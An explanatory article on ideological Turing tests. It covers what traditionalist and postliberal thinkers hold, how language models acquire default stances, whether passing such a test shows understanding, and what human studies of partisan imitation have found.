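# Ideological Turing Tests of Whether Language Models Can Voice Traditionalist Positions

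## What an ideological Turing test is and which positions count as traditionalist

In an ideological Turing test, someone states a political or religious view they do not hold, and people who do hold it judge whether the statement could have come from one of them. The test adapts the "imitation game" that Alan Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In that game, an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

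The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in a June 2011 post on Econlib. He was responding to Paul Krugman, the *New York Times* columnist, who had told Roell in *Books that Inspired a Liberal Economist* that liberals can explain the conservative view coherently but conservatives cannot do the same for the liberal view. Krugman made the same claim about economists, saying that Keynesians could state their opponents' case, while fierce anti-Keynesians could not even explain a Keynesian argument. He said he was speaking from experience, but Caplan's quotation omits that opening phrase.

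Caplan thought the claim self-congratulatory but testable. He proposed joining a chat room with five liberals chosen at random from people with doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among five libertarians, with libertarian readers asking the questions and voting. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. The bet depended only on that comparison, so he set no pass mark, although a voter guessing at random would pick out the impostor one time in six.

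The result of the test depends heavily on who judges it. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, defines the test by whether "outside observers" can tell the pretender from the true believer. But outsiders can only compare a statement with their own idea of the view, which may be a caricature. A reader commenting on Caplan's post argued that a liberal posing as a conservative would probably fool other liberals much more easily than he would fool conservatives. In Caplan's version, people who hold the view are the judges, and this version is the one that matters for the positions below.

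To make the test fair, he added that intellectuals should compete with intellectuals and entertainers with entertainers (a point he took from the economist Don Boudreaux), and that both competitors should come from the same field. He expected to win because nobody could earn a doctorate in economics at Princeton in his day without learning Keynesian macroeconomics and the standard arguments about market failure, but a student could finish without learning how libertarianism differs from conservatism, let alone the main arguments for either. On this account, people fail the test because they have never had to study the other side, however intelligent or well-meaning they are. The same explanation may apply to language models, whose training data is something like a syllabus. Others have since run versions of the test.

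### What the positions hold

"Traditionalist positions" serves here as an umbrella term for three bodies of opinion that overlap without coinciding.

Religious conservatism is the view that God has established a moral order, which people know through scripture, church teaching or religious law, and that public life should honour it, above all in marriage, the raising of children and schooling. Evangelical Protestants, Catholics, Latter-day Saints, Orthodox Jews and Muslims each have their own version. Traditionalism, in the narrower sense that comes from Edmund Burke, is the view that custom and long experience are more trustworthy than abstract schemes of reform. Postliberalism is the view that politics should aim at a substantive common good, and that liberalism damages family, faith and community by putting individual choice first. "Liberalism" here means the tradition that began with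 Hobbes and Locke, which includes most of the free-market right as well as the left. The best-known American postliberals are Patrick Deneen, a political theorist at the University of Notre Dame, and Adrian Vermeule, a professor at Harvard Law School. Postliberalism also has a left wing, mostly in Britain.

Postliberals use *common good* to mean something people can have only together, such as peace, justice or a decent public culture. It is more than the sum of what individuals want. Vermeule (2020), in *Beyond Originalism*, argued that government exists to direct people towards this good, that strong rule for its sake is legitimate, and that judges and officials should read the American Constitution with that good in mind. The principles he lists include respect for authority and for the hierarchies a society needs, solidarity within families and unions, and subsidiarity, which means that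 larger bodies should help smaller ones do their work rather than replace them. He also wants the state to be openly willing to legislate morality, because he thinks every law already rests on some moral view and a state that claims to be neutral is enforcing a morality without admitting it.

*Natural law* defines what that good consists of. Deneen set out the idea in *Unsustainable Liberalism*, a 2012 essay in First Things that draws on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. On this view, human beings have a fixed nature and a proper end, and they deform themselves when they act against it. Liberty is therefore the learned capacity to govern one's own appetites. A person ruled by cravings is not free, even if few laws bind him, whereas liberals consider a person free wherever the law leaves him alone.

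Deneen argues that liberal societies decline because of two assumptions they start from. The first is that human beings are by nature separate individuals, bound only by ties they choose. The second is that humanity stands apart from nature and may master it. Once people accept the first, they have to justify every bond as a choice, including marriage and the bond between parent and child. Churches, neighbourhoods and families lose the power to shape conduct through informal expectations. Law has to replace custom, so the state grows as the individual becomes freer. The second assumption supports an economy that depends on endless growth. Deneen concludes that liberal societies cannot last, because they live on a moral and material inheritance that they do not replenish.

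The writer Russell Kirk made the standard American case for *inherited authority*. His *Ten Conservative Principles* begins with an enduring moral order and a constant human nature, then turns to "prescription", meaning rights and duties whose authority comes mainly from their age. Kirk argues that a custom that has survived for centuries carries the results of more trials than any one person could make, so a reformer who abolishes it destroys more than he can see. He also argues that because people are imperfect, no perfect society is possible, and those who promise one do great harm. Kirk accepted change, but wanted it to be gradual and suited to the society that has to live with it.

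A classic source in Catholic teaching for the claim that *the family comes before the state* is *Rerum novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on capital and labour. Leo calls the household a true society, "older than any State", with rights and duties of its own. He later concludes that these rights are prior to those of the wider community and rest more directly on nature. He reaches this conclusion from an argument for private property, which holds that a father can provide for his children only if he owns something productive that he can pass on. Church Life Journal's *The Accomplishment of Leo XIII* reconstructs this step using the premise that nobody can dispose of what he does not have.

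*Limits on markets and on individual choice* follow from these views, and traditionalists see them as one limit. Deneen complains that the left removes restraints on sexual conduct but condemns a market in which sex sells, while the right praises family values but denies that markets weaken families. He thinks both sides treat individual choice as central.

### Where the holders disagree

Traditionalist groups overlap in membership. *What Does It Mean to Be Conservative* (Echols, 2026), which speaks for the Family Research Council, an evangelical lobby, recommends Kirk's ten principles to Christian voters for judging candidates. But traditionalists who agree on a moral order can still disagree sharply about what to do, most of all about the central state.

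Kirk wanted communities to make the decisions that affect them most, and he warned that no corps of civil servants, however well trained, can confer justice on people who have lost their old responsibilities. Vermeule wants a powerful presidency ruling over a powerful bureaucracy. In 2012 Deneen was much nearer to Kirk, asking for stronger federalism and a wide variety of local norms. He kept to that remedy in his 2018 book *Why Liberalism Failed*. Vermeule's review in American Affairs, *Integration from Within*, praises the book's diagnosis but rejects its cure as "vague communitarian localism". It argues that local communities would survive only as long as the state tolerated them, because a hostile state that cannot suppress all of them at once can still suppress any one of them. Vermeule wants people with a definite idea of the good to take posts inside liberal institutions, as Joseph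 and Daniel served foreign kings in the Bible, and turn the bureaucracy to new ends. According to The Bulwark's *JD Vance’s Ideas Will Never Work*, a critical account, Deneen took up this challenge in his 2023 book *Regime Change*, so even a request for "Deneen's view" should specify a date.

Kirk holds that freedom depends on private ownership and that economic levelling is not progress. Vermeule holds that property rights must give way where they stop the state from enforcing duties of solidarity. He favours unions and guilds, wants the state to protect workers from employers and the environment from corporations, and denies that anyone has a constitutional right to refuse vaccination. Someone who knows postliberalism only from its place on a left-right scale seems likely to imagine a free-market Republican with stronger religious convictions, and would then get nearly all of these views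 of Vermeule's wrong.

Traditionalists also disagree about the American founding. Vincent Phillip Muñoz, Deneen's colleague, wrote in Public Discourse that Deneen's diagnosis was right but that he understated what a return to the founding principles could do. First Things' *Sustaining Liberalism* (2012) quotes a passage in which Muñoz suggests that Americans have departed from a healthy liberalism and given in to temptations that it makes possible but does not require. Daniel Mahoney, who answered Deneen in First Things' *The Art of Liberty*, thought liberalism was far more varied, in theory and in practice, than Deneen allowed. The Heritage Foundation's *Adrian Vermeule’s Sixteenth-Century Constitutionalism* treats Vermeule as an enemy of the Constitution that conservatives ought to defend. Deneen calls contemporary conservatism "a species of liberalism".

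Religion also divides traditionalists. The Dispatch counts Deneen and Vermeule among a group of Catholic integralists who, it says, hold that the Church may direct the state to support it, even by backing Church law with civil penalties. A Baptist who agrees with them about marriage and abortion has reasons within his own tradition to reject that view. Traditionalists also differ in temper, which a careless imitator could easily miss. Kirk calls conservatism "the negation of ideology", a state of mind with no founding text. Vermeule, replying to a similar modesty in Deneen, argues that in politics it takes a comprehensive theory to beat a comprehensive theory.

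Traditionalists of different kinds may react differently to the same statement, such as this invented one: "Washington should use its agencies to raise wages and strengthen unions, because the law teaches people what to want." A reader of Vermeule might accept it as written by someone who shares their position. An admirer of Kirk would probably object to giving Washington this role, and an evangelical might wonder why nothing in it comes from scripture. A test on "traditionalist" views in general would combine these reactions, so testers have to define adherents by a particular position, using a criterion they fix beforehand.

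### How a language model comes by a default stance

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it on a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. To predict well, the model has to match the style of whatever it is continuing, whether a sermon or a law review article, so at this stage it can write in many voices but has no settled one.

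A model must get most of its ability to speak as a traditionalist from this training text, so Caplan's point about the syllabus applies. The text includes what traditionalists write for one another and what journalists and opponents write about them. If there is much more of the second kind, the model may reproduce the position as its critics describe it. Developers seldom publish enough detail about the mixture for outsiders to check the proportions.

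A second stage turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample conversations. Raters then compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those the raters chose. At some companies, another model does part of the rating, following written principles. This training gives the assistant a recognisable manner, and it often answers disputed moral questions with a cautious survey of opinions.

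Preference training can also magnify a mild lean, even one that nobody intended. Suppose a model is equally likely to explain marriage in secular or religious terms, and raters choose the secular answer 60 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical treatment, the trained model's odds of giving the secular answer are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, where β measures how firmly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model would give the secular answer about 98 per cent of the time. Real training stops short of this theoretical result.

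Instructions are the last influence on what a model writes. The operator, the company or institution that builds a product on the model, can add instructions before every conversation. A Catholic school could tell its tutoring program to answer in line with Church teaching, and a bank could tell its program to avoid politics. Users can also give instructions, such as asking for the case from natural law. Both kinds of instructions change what the model writes without changing the model itself.

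A model's *default stance* is the set of positions, framings and omissions in its answer to a plain question, such as "What is marriage for?", when nobody has named a viewpoint. It can vary between products, because an operator's instructions may shape the answer even if they mention no viewpoint, and between attempts, because most products generate text with some randomness. The default stance is also distinct from the ability to argue for a position on request. One model could give a secular answer to the plain question and, when asked, write a defence of indissoluble marriage that a Thomist would endorse, while another could do neither well.

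We still need to ask whether a language model can state traditionalist positions so that the people who hold them accept the statement as one of their own. If it can, what would that show about its grasp of those views and about the complaint that AI is "woke"?

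## What it means to pass, and whether passing shows understanding

Adherents can accept an outsider's statement in three senses. It is *indistinguishable* if they cannot tell it from a statement by one of their own. It earns *recognition* if they agree that it reports their view correctly, whoever wrote it. It earns *endorsement* if they would make the same case themselves. Caplan's chat room tests only the first, whether judges can spot the impostor. Other definitions do not separate the standards. Pablo's *Ideological Turing test*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test of whether someone can state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively" as their proponents do, but does not specify who has to find the statement persuasive.

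A statement can meet any one of these standards and fail the others. Many sincere believers argue badly, so a rambling letter against Sunday shopping may convince a Catholic judge that a parishioner wrote it, even if she thinks it gets Church teaching wrong and would never argue that way herself. Believers may recognize their view in an encyclopedia entry on the Sabbath, but its detached tone shows that the writer is not speaking as a believer, and nobody would use it as an argument. A campaigner for Sunday closing might endorse an outsider's argument about the health of shop workers, even though she knows that an outsider made it and that it is not why she and her allies want the shops shut.

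A statement can pass without persuading opponents. The health argument might win over a secular trade unionist because it leaves God out, while an argument from the commandment to keep the Sabbath probably wouldn't. In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, the philosopher Michael Hannon argues that the wish to persuade can get in the way of understanding, because people who argue politics in order to win often become more entrenched. When he asks his brother why he likes video game magazines, he wants to understand his brother better, not to be convinced that the magazines are valuable. Passing doesn't require agreement either, since, as Hannon points out, we can understand people and still disagree with them.

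Judges who reject a statement may object to its content or to its attitude, so it helps to score accuracy and sympathy separately. *Accuracy* is how far a statement gives the claims, reasons and priorities that adherents actually hold. *Sympathy* is how far it presents the position as one a reasonable person could hold, without requiring agreement. "They want the shops shut because they think God demands it, and they will use the law on people who disagree" is roughly accurate about many supporters of Sunday laws, but it doesn't show why anyone would find the idea attractive. "They just want everyone to have more family time" is sympathetic but inaccurate, because it leaves out worship. A statement can also get the priorities wrong even when every claim is right. A believer who cares most about worship, then family, then rest may not recognise herself in a statement that puts rest first and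 worship last.

### Three statements on Sunday trading

The three statements below are invented examples. Each is an attempt to make the case for restricting Sunday trading, and the imagined judge is a practising Catholic who supports such a law.

*Illustration: a report from outside.*

> Many religious conservatives support limits on Sunday trading because they regard Sunday as a holy day. They believe shops should close so that people can attend church and spend time with their families, and they say shop workers need a guaranteed day off. Critics reply that the law should not impose one religion's day of rest on everybody.

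*Illustration: in-group phrases without an argument.*

> Sunday is the Lord's Day, and a people that forgets the Lord's Day forgets who it is. We must recover the permanent things, defend the domestic church and say no to the throwaway culture. Man was made for worship. Subsidiarity and the common good demand nothing less.

*Illustration: an argument from the tradition's own premises.*

> God commanded rest for the servant as well as the master, because we owe him worship together and a man who has to work cannot join in. A free Tuesday is no substitute, since my family and my parish cannot gather if each of us rests on a different day. If the law leaves closing to choice, the shopkeeper who closes loses trade to the one who opens, and soon neither he nor his staff has any choice. So the law should keep one day of rest for all of us, with exceptions for hospitals and others whose work cannot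 wait.

| Statement | Indistinguishable? | Recognised as accurate? | Endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report from outside | No | Mostly | No |
| In-group phrases | Perhaps, on a quick reading | In part | No |
| Argument from premises | Probably | Yes | Probably |

The judge would spot the outside report at once from the word "they" and from the critics' reply at the end. She would agree that it is mostly right. But the writer treats holiness as a feeling some people have about Sunday, whereas she thinks everyone owes God worship, whatever they feel.

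She might accept the in-group phrases if she were skimming. "The permanent things" is a favourite of Kirk's admirers, "domestic church" is a Catholic name for the family, and Pope Francis made "throwaway culture" familiar. But the writer never explains why shops should close. He also misuses *subsidiarity*. That principle protects smaller bodies, so without further argument it seems to favour letting each town decide.

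In the last illustration, the writer explains why rest must be shared and why voluntary closing would fail. Some Catholics would still want the answer to mention the Mass or the Resurrection, so it would not win every vote. A secular reader could delete the opening sentence and find the rest just as convincing, but the judge finds the main reason in that sentence.

### Why adherents have a veto

The idea that believers should have the final say on descriptions of their beliefs is older than Caplan's test. In *Comparative Religion*, an essay on how scholars should study other people's faiths, Wilfred Cantwell Smith proposed that a statement about a religion is valid only if its believers can acknowledge it. He said that anything he wrote about Islam as a living faith was valid only so far as Muslims could say "amen" to it. By "religion" he meant the faith in people's hearts, not the institutions,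 doctrines and rituals that anyone can examine. An outsider has to infer that faith from what believers say, make and do, and nobody is better qualified than the believers to check the inference.

He limited this veto in three ways that matter for political positions. Believers have no special authority over external facts, so a non-Christian might write an authoritative history of the Church. They can speak only for the present, because a faith changes. And their approval does not prove a statement true, since a writer can "flatter or beguile" them. On Sunday trading, adherents can therefore veto an account of why they want shops closed, but not a claim about whether closing them brings families together.

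Cantwell Smith also thought that an outsider could sometimes state a faith better than its believers. His example was *The Call of the Minaret* (1956) by Kenneth Cragg, an Anglican priest. He reported that even some Muslims had admitted in private that its first part explained Islam to Christians more effectively than any modern Muslim had.

Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist, wanted critics to do more than state a position in a way the other side could acknowledge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett passed on his rules in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* and called them the best antidote to caricaturing opponents. The critic must first restate an opponent's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the opponent says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2014). The critic must then list any points of agreement and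 mention anything he has learned from his opponent before criticising (extract in *Tools for thinking*, kottke.org).

Rapoport's first rule requires a strong form of endorsement, in which believers wish they had written the statement themselves. Such a statement is probably better than what most believers write, so it may stand out among the genuine ones and make an impostor easier to catch. An outsider who only wants to fool the judges should aim for an ordinary statement. Following the rule also takes a lot of work, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observes that critics almost never do it and that in many cases it may not be worth the effort.

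### From passing to understanding

People who value the test usually think that passing it shows understanding. Their argument can take this form:

1. To understand a view is to be able to state its claims, give its reasons and apply them to new cases as its holders would.
2. Adherents can generally tell whether a speaker is doing this.
3. Adherents questioned this speaker and accepted the answers as those of a genuine holder.
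4. Understanding explains that result better than copying, stock phrases or careless judging would.
5. So the speaker probably understands the view.

The economics blogger Noah Smith attacked this reasoning on Noahpinion. He argued that an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers, so an impostor could pass by memorising them all. He called this Chinese Room tactics, after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. As an example, Smith imagined posing as an adherent of Austrian economics, a free-market school whose followers start from the axiom that "humans act". Asked why we must accept the axiom, he gave a fluent paragraph from the Mises Institute's website, then admitted that it made no sense to him. He suspected that a judge might well prefer him to a real adherent who had memorised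 the website less carefully.

One of his readers replied that the same complaint would count against almost every exam. Another, who knew mathematics exams, said that memorising theorems helps a student only up to a point, because professors change the questions until only someone with real insight can answer them. He doubted that this would work in every subject, but it seems to work for Sunday trading. Suppose the question is whether a supermarket with no staff, only cameras and self-service tills, must close on Sundays. A memorised line about tired shop workers doesn't answer this, but someone who follows the full argument can see that the servant's rest is no longer at stake in this shop, that its rivals still lose trade if they close, and that much now depends on whether Sunday rest is also for the customers. Adherents may disagree about the answer, but they should be able to tell whether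 a speaker has found the difficulty.

Smith's real-life example was Alan Sokal, a physicist who got a parody of postmodern scholarship into the cultural studies journal *Social Text*. But two of Smith's readers said the editors later explained that they would have rejected the article from a humanities scholar, because its points were outdated, and that it interested them because a physicist had written it. If so, Sokal was published as a useful outside ally and did not pass as an insider. Smith was sceptical of this account, and one of the readers was relying on memory. In any case, an editor deciding whether to print an article is doing a different job from a judge trying to catch an impostor.

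Smith also asked what it could mean to understand a logically incoherent view. On the definition above, it means knowing which claims its holders keep together and what they do when someone points out the conflict. He wondered, too, whether to believe a person who passes and then says he understood nothing. In this argument, passing is only evidence of understanding, so the person can rebut it by showing the web page he copied from. If passing defined understanding, we would have to call him mistaken.

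His last complaint was that people mostly invoke the test to make an opponent argue in their terms and from their premises, which amounts to asking for a handicap. That may be a fair description of online debates, but an outsider who actually takes the test adopts those terms only during it and can return to his own afterwards.

#### Passwords and second first languages

Members of the group use the in-group phrases in the second illustration to recognise one another, but an outsider can learn the phrases without learning what they are for. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between two ways of knowing a language explains the problem. *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry* (Cooper, 2015) describes a traveller with a phrasebook as using a *second language*, matching foreign sentences to sentences in his own. A person with a *second first language* has learned it much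 as a child does, without translating, and at least understands the beliefs and customs that go with it. She can also give an old expression a new use that makes sense to other speakers. MacIntyre called this ability "knowing how to go on and go further", and the question about the unstaffed supermarket tests it.

He applied the distinction to traditions of thought. The book *One True Life*, which the blog post *A second "first language"* (2023) quotes, follows him in saying that people learn traditions "as second first languages or not at all". It calls phrasebook sentences "tokens". A tourist who can ask in German where the toilets are has a useful token, but nobody would say he speaks German.

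One of MacIntyre's examples shows what translation can lose. Corfield (2006), in *More about MacIntyre*, retells his case of a person in Ireland in 1700 who belongs to both the Irish and the English communities. The Irish call one place Doire Colmcille, St Columba's oak grove since 546. The English call it Londonderry, and to use that name is to accept that the seventeenth-century settlement there was legitimate. Modern speakers can easily describe both sides, but MacIntyre thought that in gaining this ability they had lost the shared background needed to settle serious disagreements. In the outside report on Sunday trading, the writer likewise translates a duty to God into a belief that some people have, so smoothly that a secular reader may not notice the change.

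Taken strictly, MacIntyre's view might seem to rule out nearly every outsider. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt that traditions can be so closed. He argued that we have no grounds for thinking another people's words mean anything unless we can match the words to ours at least roughly, and if we can do that, their way of thinking is not wholly foreign to us. John Haldane, a philosopher sympathetic to MacIntyre, added that MacIntyre himself wrote informatively about cultures whose ideas he called untranslatable.

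Cooper answers that MacIntyre meant something weaker. Two traditions may be mutually untranslatable for a time, until someone who knows both well invents a way to translate between them, as MacIntyre thought Thomas Aquinas did for the followers of Aristotle and Augustine. Cooper also sees no sharp line between phrasebook knowledge and full fluency. MacIntyre's reply to Haldane supports using adherents as judges. He held that each language has its own standards of good translation, so a version that satisfies speakers of one may be unacceptable to speakers of the other. The secular reader's satisfaction with the outside report therefore does not show how well it translates the Catholic's view.

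#### Fluency without belief

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer the best reason to think that an outsider can become fluent without converting. They call this fluency *interactional expertise*, which means command of a practice's language gained by talking with its practitioners, without taking part in the practice. *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017) describes how Collins tested his own. After many years among physicists who study gravitational waves, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered technical questions. Nine physicists from the field judged the answers. Seven could not tell who was the physicist, and the other two chose Collins.

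The same method can also expose people who lack this fluency. Blind people scored 86 per cent at passing as sighted, while sighted people scored 13 per cent at passing as blind. Collins and colleagues attribute the gap to exposure, since blind people have heard sighted people talk all their lives, but sighted people seldom hear blind people talk among themselves. The earlier *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006) also found that judges could not tell people well socialised in a group's language from full practitioners, but could pick out those who were not. A secular woman who has spent twenty years in a Catholic family may likewise be able to pass as Catholic. She could know how Catholics argue about Sunday, what embarrasses them and which reasons they leave unspoken, without sharing their beliefs.

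Failure is harder to interpret. One of Noah Smith's readers, who had followed a contest between Catholics and atheists, thought that well-informed contestants all knew the facts about the other side, so judges could tell them apart only by emotion, emphasis and style. If he is right, an outsider who knows a position well may still fail because of how he expresses it.

Beyond fluency, Hannon wants what German writers called *Verstehen*, a grasp of what an action means to the person doing it. To understand why a man he calls Harris voted for Donald Trump, we have to identify what Harris found desirable in his goal and recognise it as a good from his point of view. Hannon regards Caplan's test as a useful but imperfect check on whether we have done this. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, also treat it as a measure of open-mindedness and perspective-taking.

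One weakness of the check is that judges see only the written statement. A man who left the Church in anger might write a flawless case for keeping Sunday holy while despising the practice. His statement would score high on sympathy because it presents the view as reasonable, even though he feels no sympathy for it. To write it so well, he must know what believers value in the practice, but he may no longer be able to see it as they do.

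Hannon also cautions that some lives may be too different from ours to imagine. People who fail to make sense of a view may conclude that it makes no sense, when the fault lies in their imagination. An outsider can understand a view without agreeing with it, but Hannon worries that it is hard to keep up another person's outlook without coming to find it partly right.

### When the speaker is a model

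Copying is a much more likely explanation for a pass when a model has been trained on the tradition's own texts. Noah Smith had to find his paragraph about human action, whereas a model's training data may include hundreds of versions of the standard case for Sunday rest.

A pass is weaker evidence of understanding when a model can pass by drawing on what it has read. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that a speaker understands the view, and that anyone who understands it passes 90 per cent of the time. If a human outsider without understanding would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance that he understands to 90 per cent. If a model without understanding would pass 60 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance that it understands to only 60 per cent. To get back to 90 per cent, the judges would need questions so unlike anything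 in the training text that a model without understanding would pass only 10 per cent of the time.

A model can draw on sermons and encyclicals without reciting them, by putting their phrases into new sentences, as the writer of the second illustration did. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for learning the phrases that mark someone as a member of a group. It also rewards following the group's arguments, since a model that tracks an argument can better predict the next step. So we cannot tell from the training method alone which of the two a model has learned.

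MacIntyre's comparison with language learning only partly fits a language model. Like a child, a model begins with no language, so it does not learn Catholic speech by matching it to an earlier one. But a child also has parents who correct him and uses the words in daily life, whereas a model gets most of its ability from text. Collins and colleagues hold that tacit knowledge, the kind people rarely put into words, comes only from joining a community. If they are right, a model should do worst where adherents rely on things they seldom write down, such as what a devout family does when a child's football final falls on a Sunday morning. If it did well there, either the written record would hold more of this knowledge than their theory allows, or the judges' questions would have failed to test for it.

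A model's default stance is a poor guide to what it has learned. Judges who saw only a cautious survey of opinions, much like an outsider's report, would be right to reject it as a statement of their view, but they would learn little about what the model could write if asked.

Hannon's kind of understanding is even harder to establish for a model than for a human outsider. We assume that a human knows what it is to find something good, and ask only whether he can see the good in a particular position. We cannot assume this of a model, and a transcript of its answers will not settle it. A pass on unfamiliar questions can support the claim that the model is able to state the position, give the reasons for it and extend it to new situations in ways that adherents accept. A Catholic student who wants help defending Sunday closing needs a model with that ability, whether or not it sees anything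 good in a day of rest.

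## What tests on people have found

A model's score on an ideological Turing test is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same task, and people's results vary widely. American Democrats and Republicans can write hundred-word statements in each other's name that readers cannot tell from genuine ones. Non-Christian students in Rotterdam, answering questions set by Christian students, failed almost completely. None of the studies below tested traditionalist positions as such, although those on Christianity come close.

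### A hundred words on belonging to a party

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni ran a large version of the test in 2019 with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols, and describes it in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History. They recruited 902 people, about half Democrats and half Republicans, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each wrote at least 100 words on either "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so about half the writers had to lie, and writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 partisans then each read 16 statements, a mix of genuine and fake from both parties, and earned up to $4 for sorting them correctly.

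The readers performed at about chance, with a d-prime (a measure of how well judges tell two kinds of item apart) close to zero. They answered "real" too often, and they were no more accurate when they felt sure. Writers' forecasts of how convincing they would be were unrelated to their results. Strong partisans wrote and judged as well as mild ones, and age, education and political surroundings each made a difference of at most five percentage points.

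Neither Democrats nor Republicans were better at spotting fake members of their own party than fake members of the other. This counts against the idea that adherents make the best judges, since their inside knowledge didn't help them in this study. Mastroianni's explanation for the writers' success may also apply to the judges' failure. Americans constantly hear about both parties and know which one wants to limit immigration. If a hundred-word statement contains only what everybody knows, party members have no special knowledge that would help them judge it. Far fewer people have heard the case for subsidiarity, so the result may not carry over to less familiar views.

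The fake statements did differ from the genuine ones. Nichols tried several computer methods of telling them apart. Most did no better than the readers, but the lasso, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful predictors, was right about 70 per cent of the time. He later improved on that by adding BERT, an early language model. The difference may have nothing to do with understanding, because a program can use habits of wording that no reader would notice or care about, and a writer who knows the other party well could still have those habits. When the team asked GPT-4 to judge 48 of the statements in May 2024, it accepted them as genuine even more often than people had.

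### Reasons that opponents agree with

Brand and colleagues recruited 600 writers, 200 for each of three disputes in Britain: veganism, COVID-19 vaccines and Brexit. The writers on each topic were split evenly between the two sides. Each gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that someone on the other side might. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they themselves agreed with the reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which side the writer was on. Ten people from each side rated each reason. Because the raters were not asked to identify impostors, the study measured something closer to endorsement than to whether a statement could pass as genuine, which Mastroianni's study tested.

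The researchers set the pass mark by averaging the ratings that genuine supporters gave one another's reasons and rounding to the nearest point on the scale. An outsider's reason passed if supporters rated it at least that highly. The researchers also applied a fixed mark, which required a rating of "agree" or "strongly agree" on every topic.

| Who wrote, and as whom | Supporters' average for their own side's reasons | Passed against that average | Passed the fixed mark |
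|---|---|---|---|
| Non-vegans as vegans | 6.00 | 71% | 71% |
| Vegans as non-vegans | 4.49 | 71% | 32% |
| Leavers as Remainers | 5.12 | 64% | 46% |
| Remainers as Leavers | 5.23 | 66% | 44% |
| Vaccine opponents as supporters | 5.96 | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters as opponents | 5.57 | 54% | 49% |

Against the supporters' average, then, about 71 per cent passed on veganism, 64 per cent or slightly more on Brexit and 54 per cent on vaccines. It would be a mistake to read these figures as a ranking of how well people understand each dispute, because the pass mark moved. Non-vegans were lukewarm about their own side's reasons. Their average rounds to "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan posing as a non-vegan passed whenever a reader shrugged. On Brexit the mark was "somewhat agree", and for people posing as vaccine supporters it was "agree". With the fixed mark, people did slightly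 better on vaccines than on Brexit. (By the rounding rule, the two pass rates in the last row ought to be identical, so one of the published figures may be slightly off.)

Brand and colleagues leave open whether these rates are surprisingly high or low. Once they compared each side of a dispute with the right average, they found no good evidence that either side was better at the task than the other.

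Before anyone rated the reasons, the researchers also changed "they" to "I" and removed sarcasm and insults so that raters would not guess the writer's side. One writer had called vaccine refusers idiots who expect to become magnetic, but the raters saw "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". This editing makes sense in a test of accuracy, but it removes evidence of how sympathetically the writers could present the other side. Many of them could apparently state its views only while sneering at them, and judges who saw the original text would have spotted them immediately.

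People who passed had somewhat less hostile views of their opponents on Brexit and veganism, the only topics for which the researchers had these ratings. On Brexit, 41 per cent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38 per cent of those who failed. On veganism, the gap depended on the mark used. Under the fixed mark, 70 per cent of those who passed denied that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 per cent of those who failed. Under the moving mark, the figures were 58 and 56 per cent. Charitable people may try harder to state the other side's reasons, or knowing those reasons may make people charitable, but the results don't show which.

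Neither reading about the topic nor discussing it with opponents helped. This counts against Caplan's view that people fail because they have never studied the other side. On veganism, under the fixed mark, those who read and argued most did worse. This may be because vegans, who probably talk about veganism more than anyone, had the harder task of winning agreement from people with no strong opinion. The researchers relied on people's own estimates of how often they read and argued. They point out that people can spend hours on a subject without encountering varied people or arguments. For example, a vegan could watch a documentary against meat every week and learn little about non-vegans.

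### Imitations that are too mild

Mike Yeomans reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The straw man effect* (2022), finding that partisans had only a limited ability to reproduce the other side's case. He asked supporters and opponents of Obamacare, the American health insurance law of 2010, to describe the most common arguments on both sides, gave them an incentive to do it well, and used language-processing software to compare their imitations with genuine arguments. The imitations were generally less extreme. People who knew more about politics described their own side's arguments better, but not their opponents'.

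This conflicts with Mastroianni's result less than it seems to, because Yeomans's partisans also had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations. In both studies, software found differences that people mostly missed. Mastroianni calls that a pass because he is testing whether writers can fool readers, while Yeomans calls the imitations straw men because he is testing whether they match what the other side really says. The studies still conflict on one point, since Mastroianni's readers thought fake partisans sounded just as partisan as real ones. Experimental History suggests that the results may differ because the studies used different issues, or because listing arguments is different from writing a whole statement. The second explanation does not account for the results of Brand and colleagues, whose writers also listed reasons and did fairly well.

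Ilya Somin, a libertarian, took up Caplan's challenge in public by writing a post in the voice of a liberal. He reports in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* that more readers thought he had failed than thought he had succeeded. They knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard, so his failure is weak evidence about whether he would have fooled anyone in a blind test. His account of what went wrong is more useful, because it suggests why an imitation might come out too mild.

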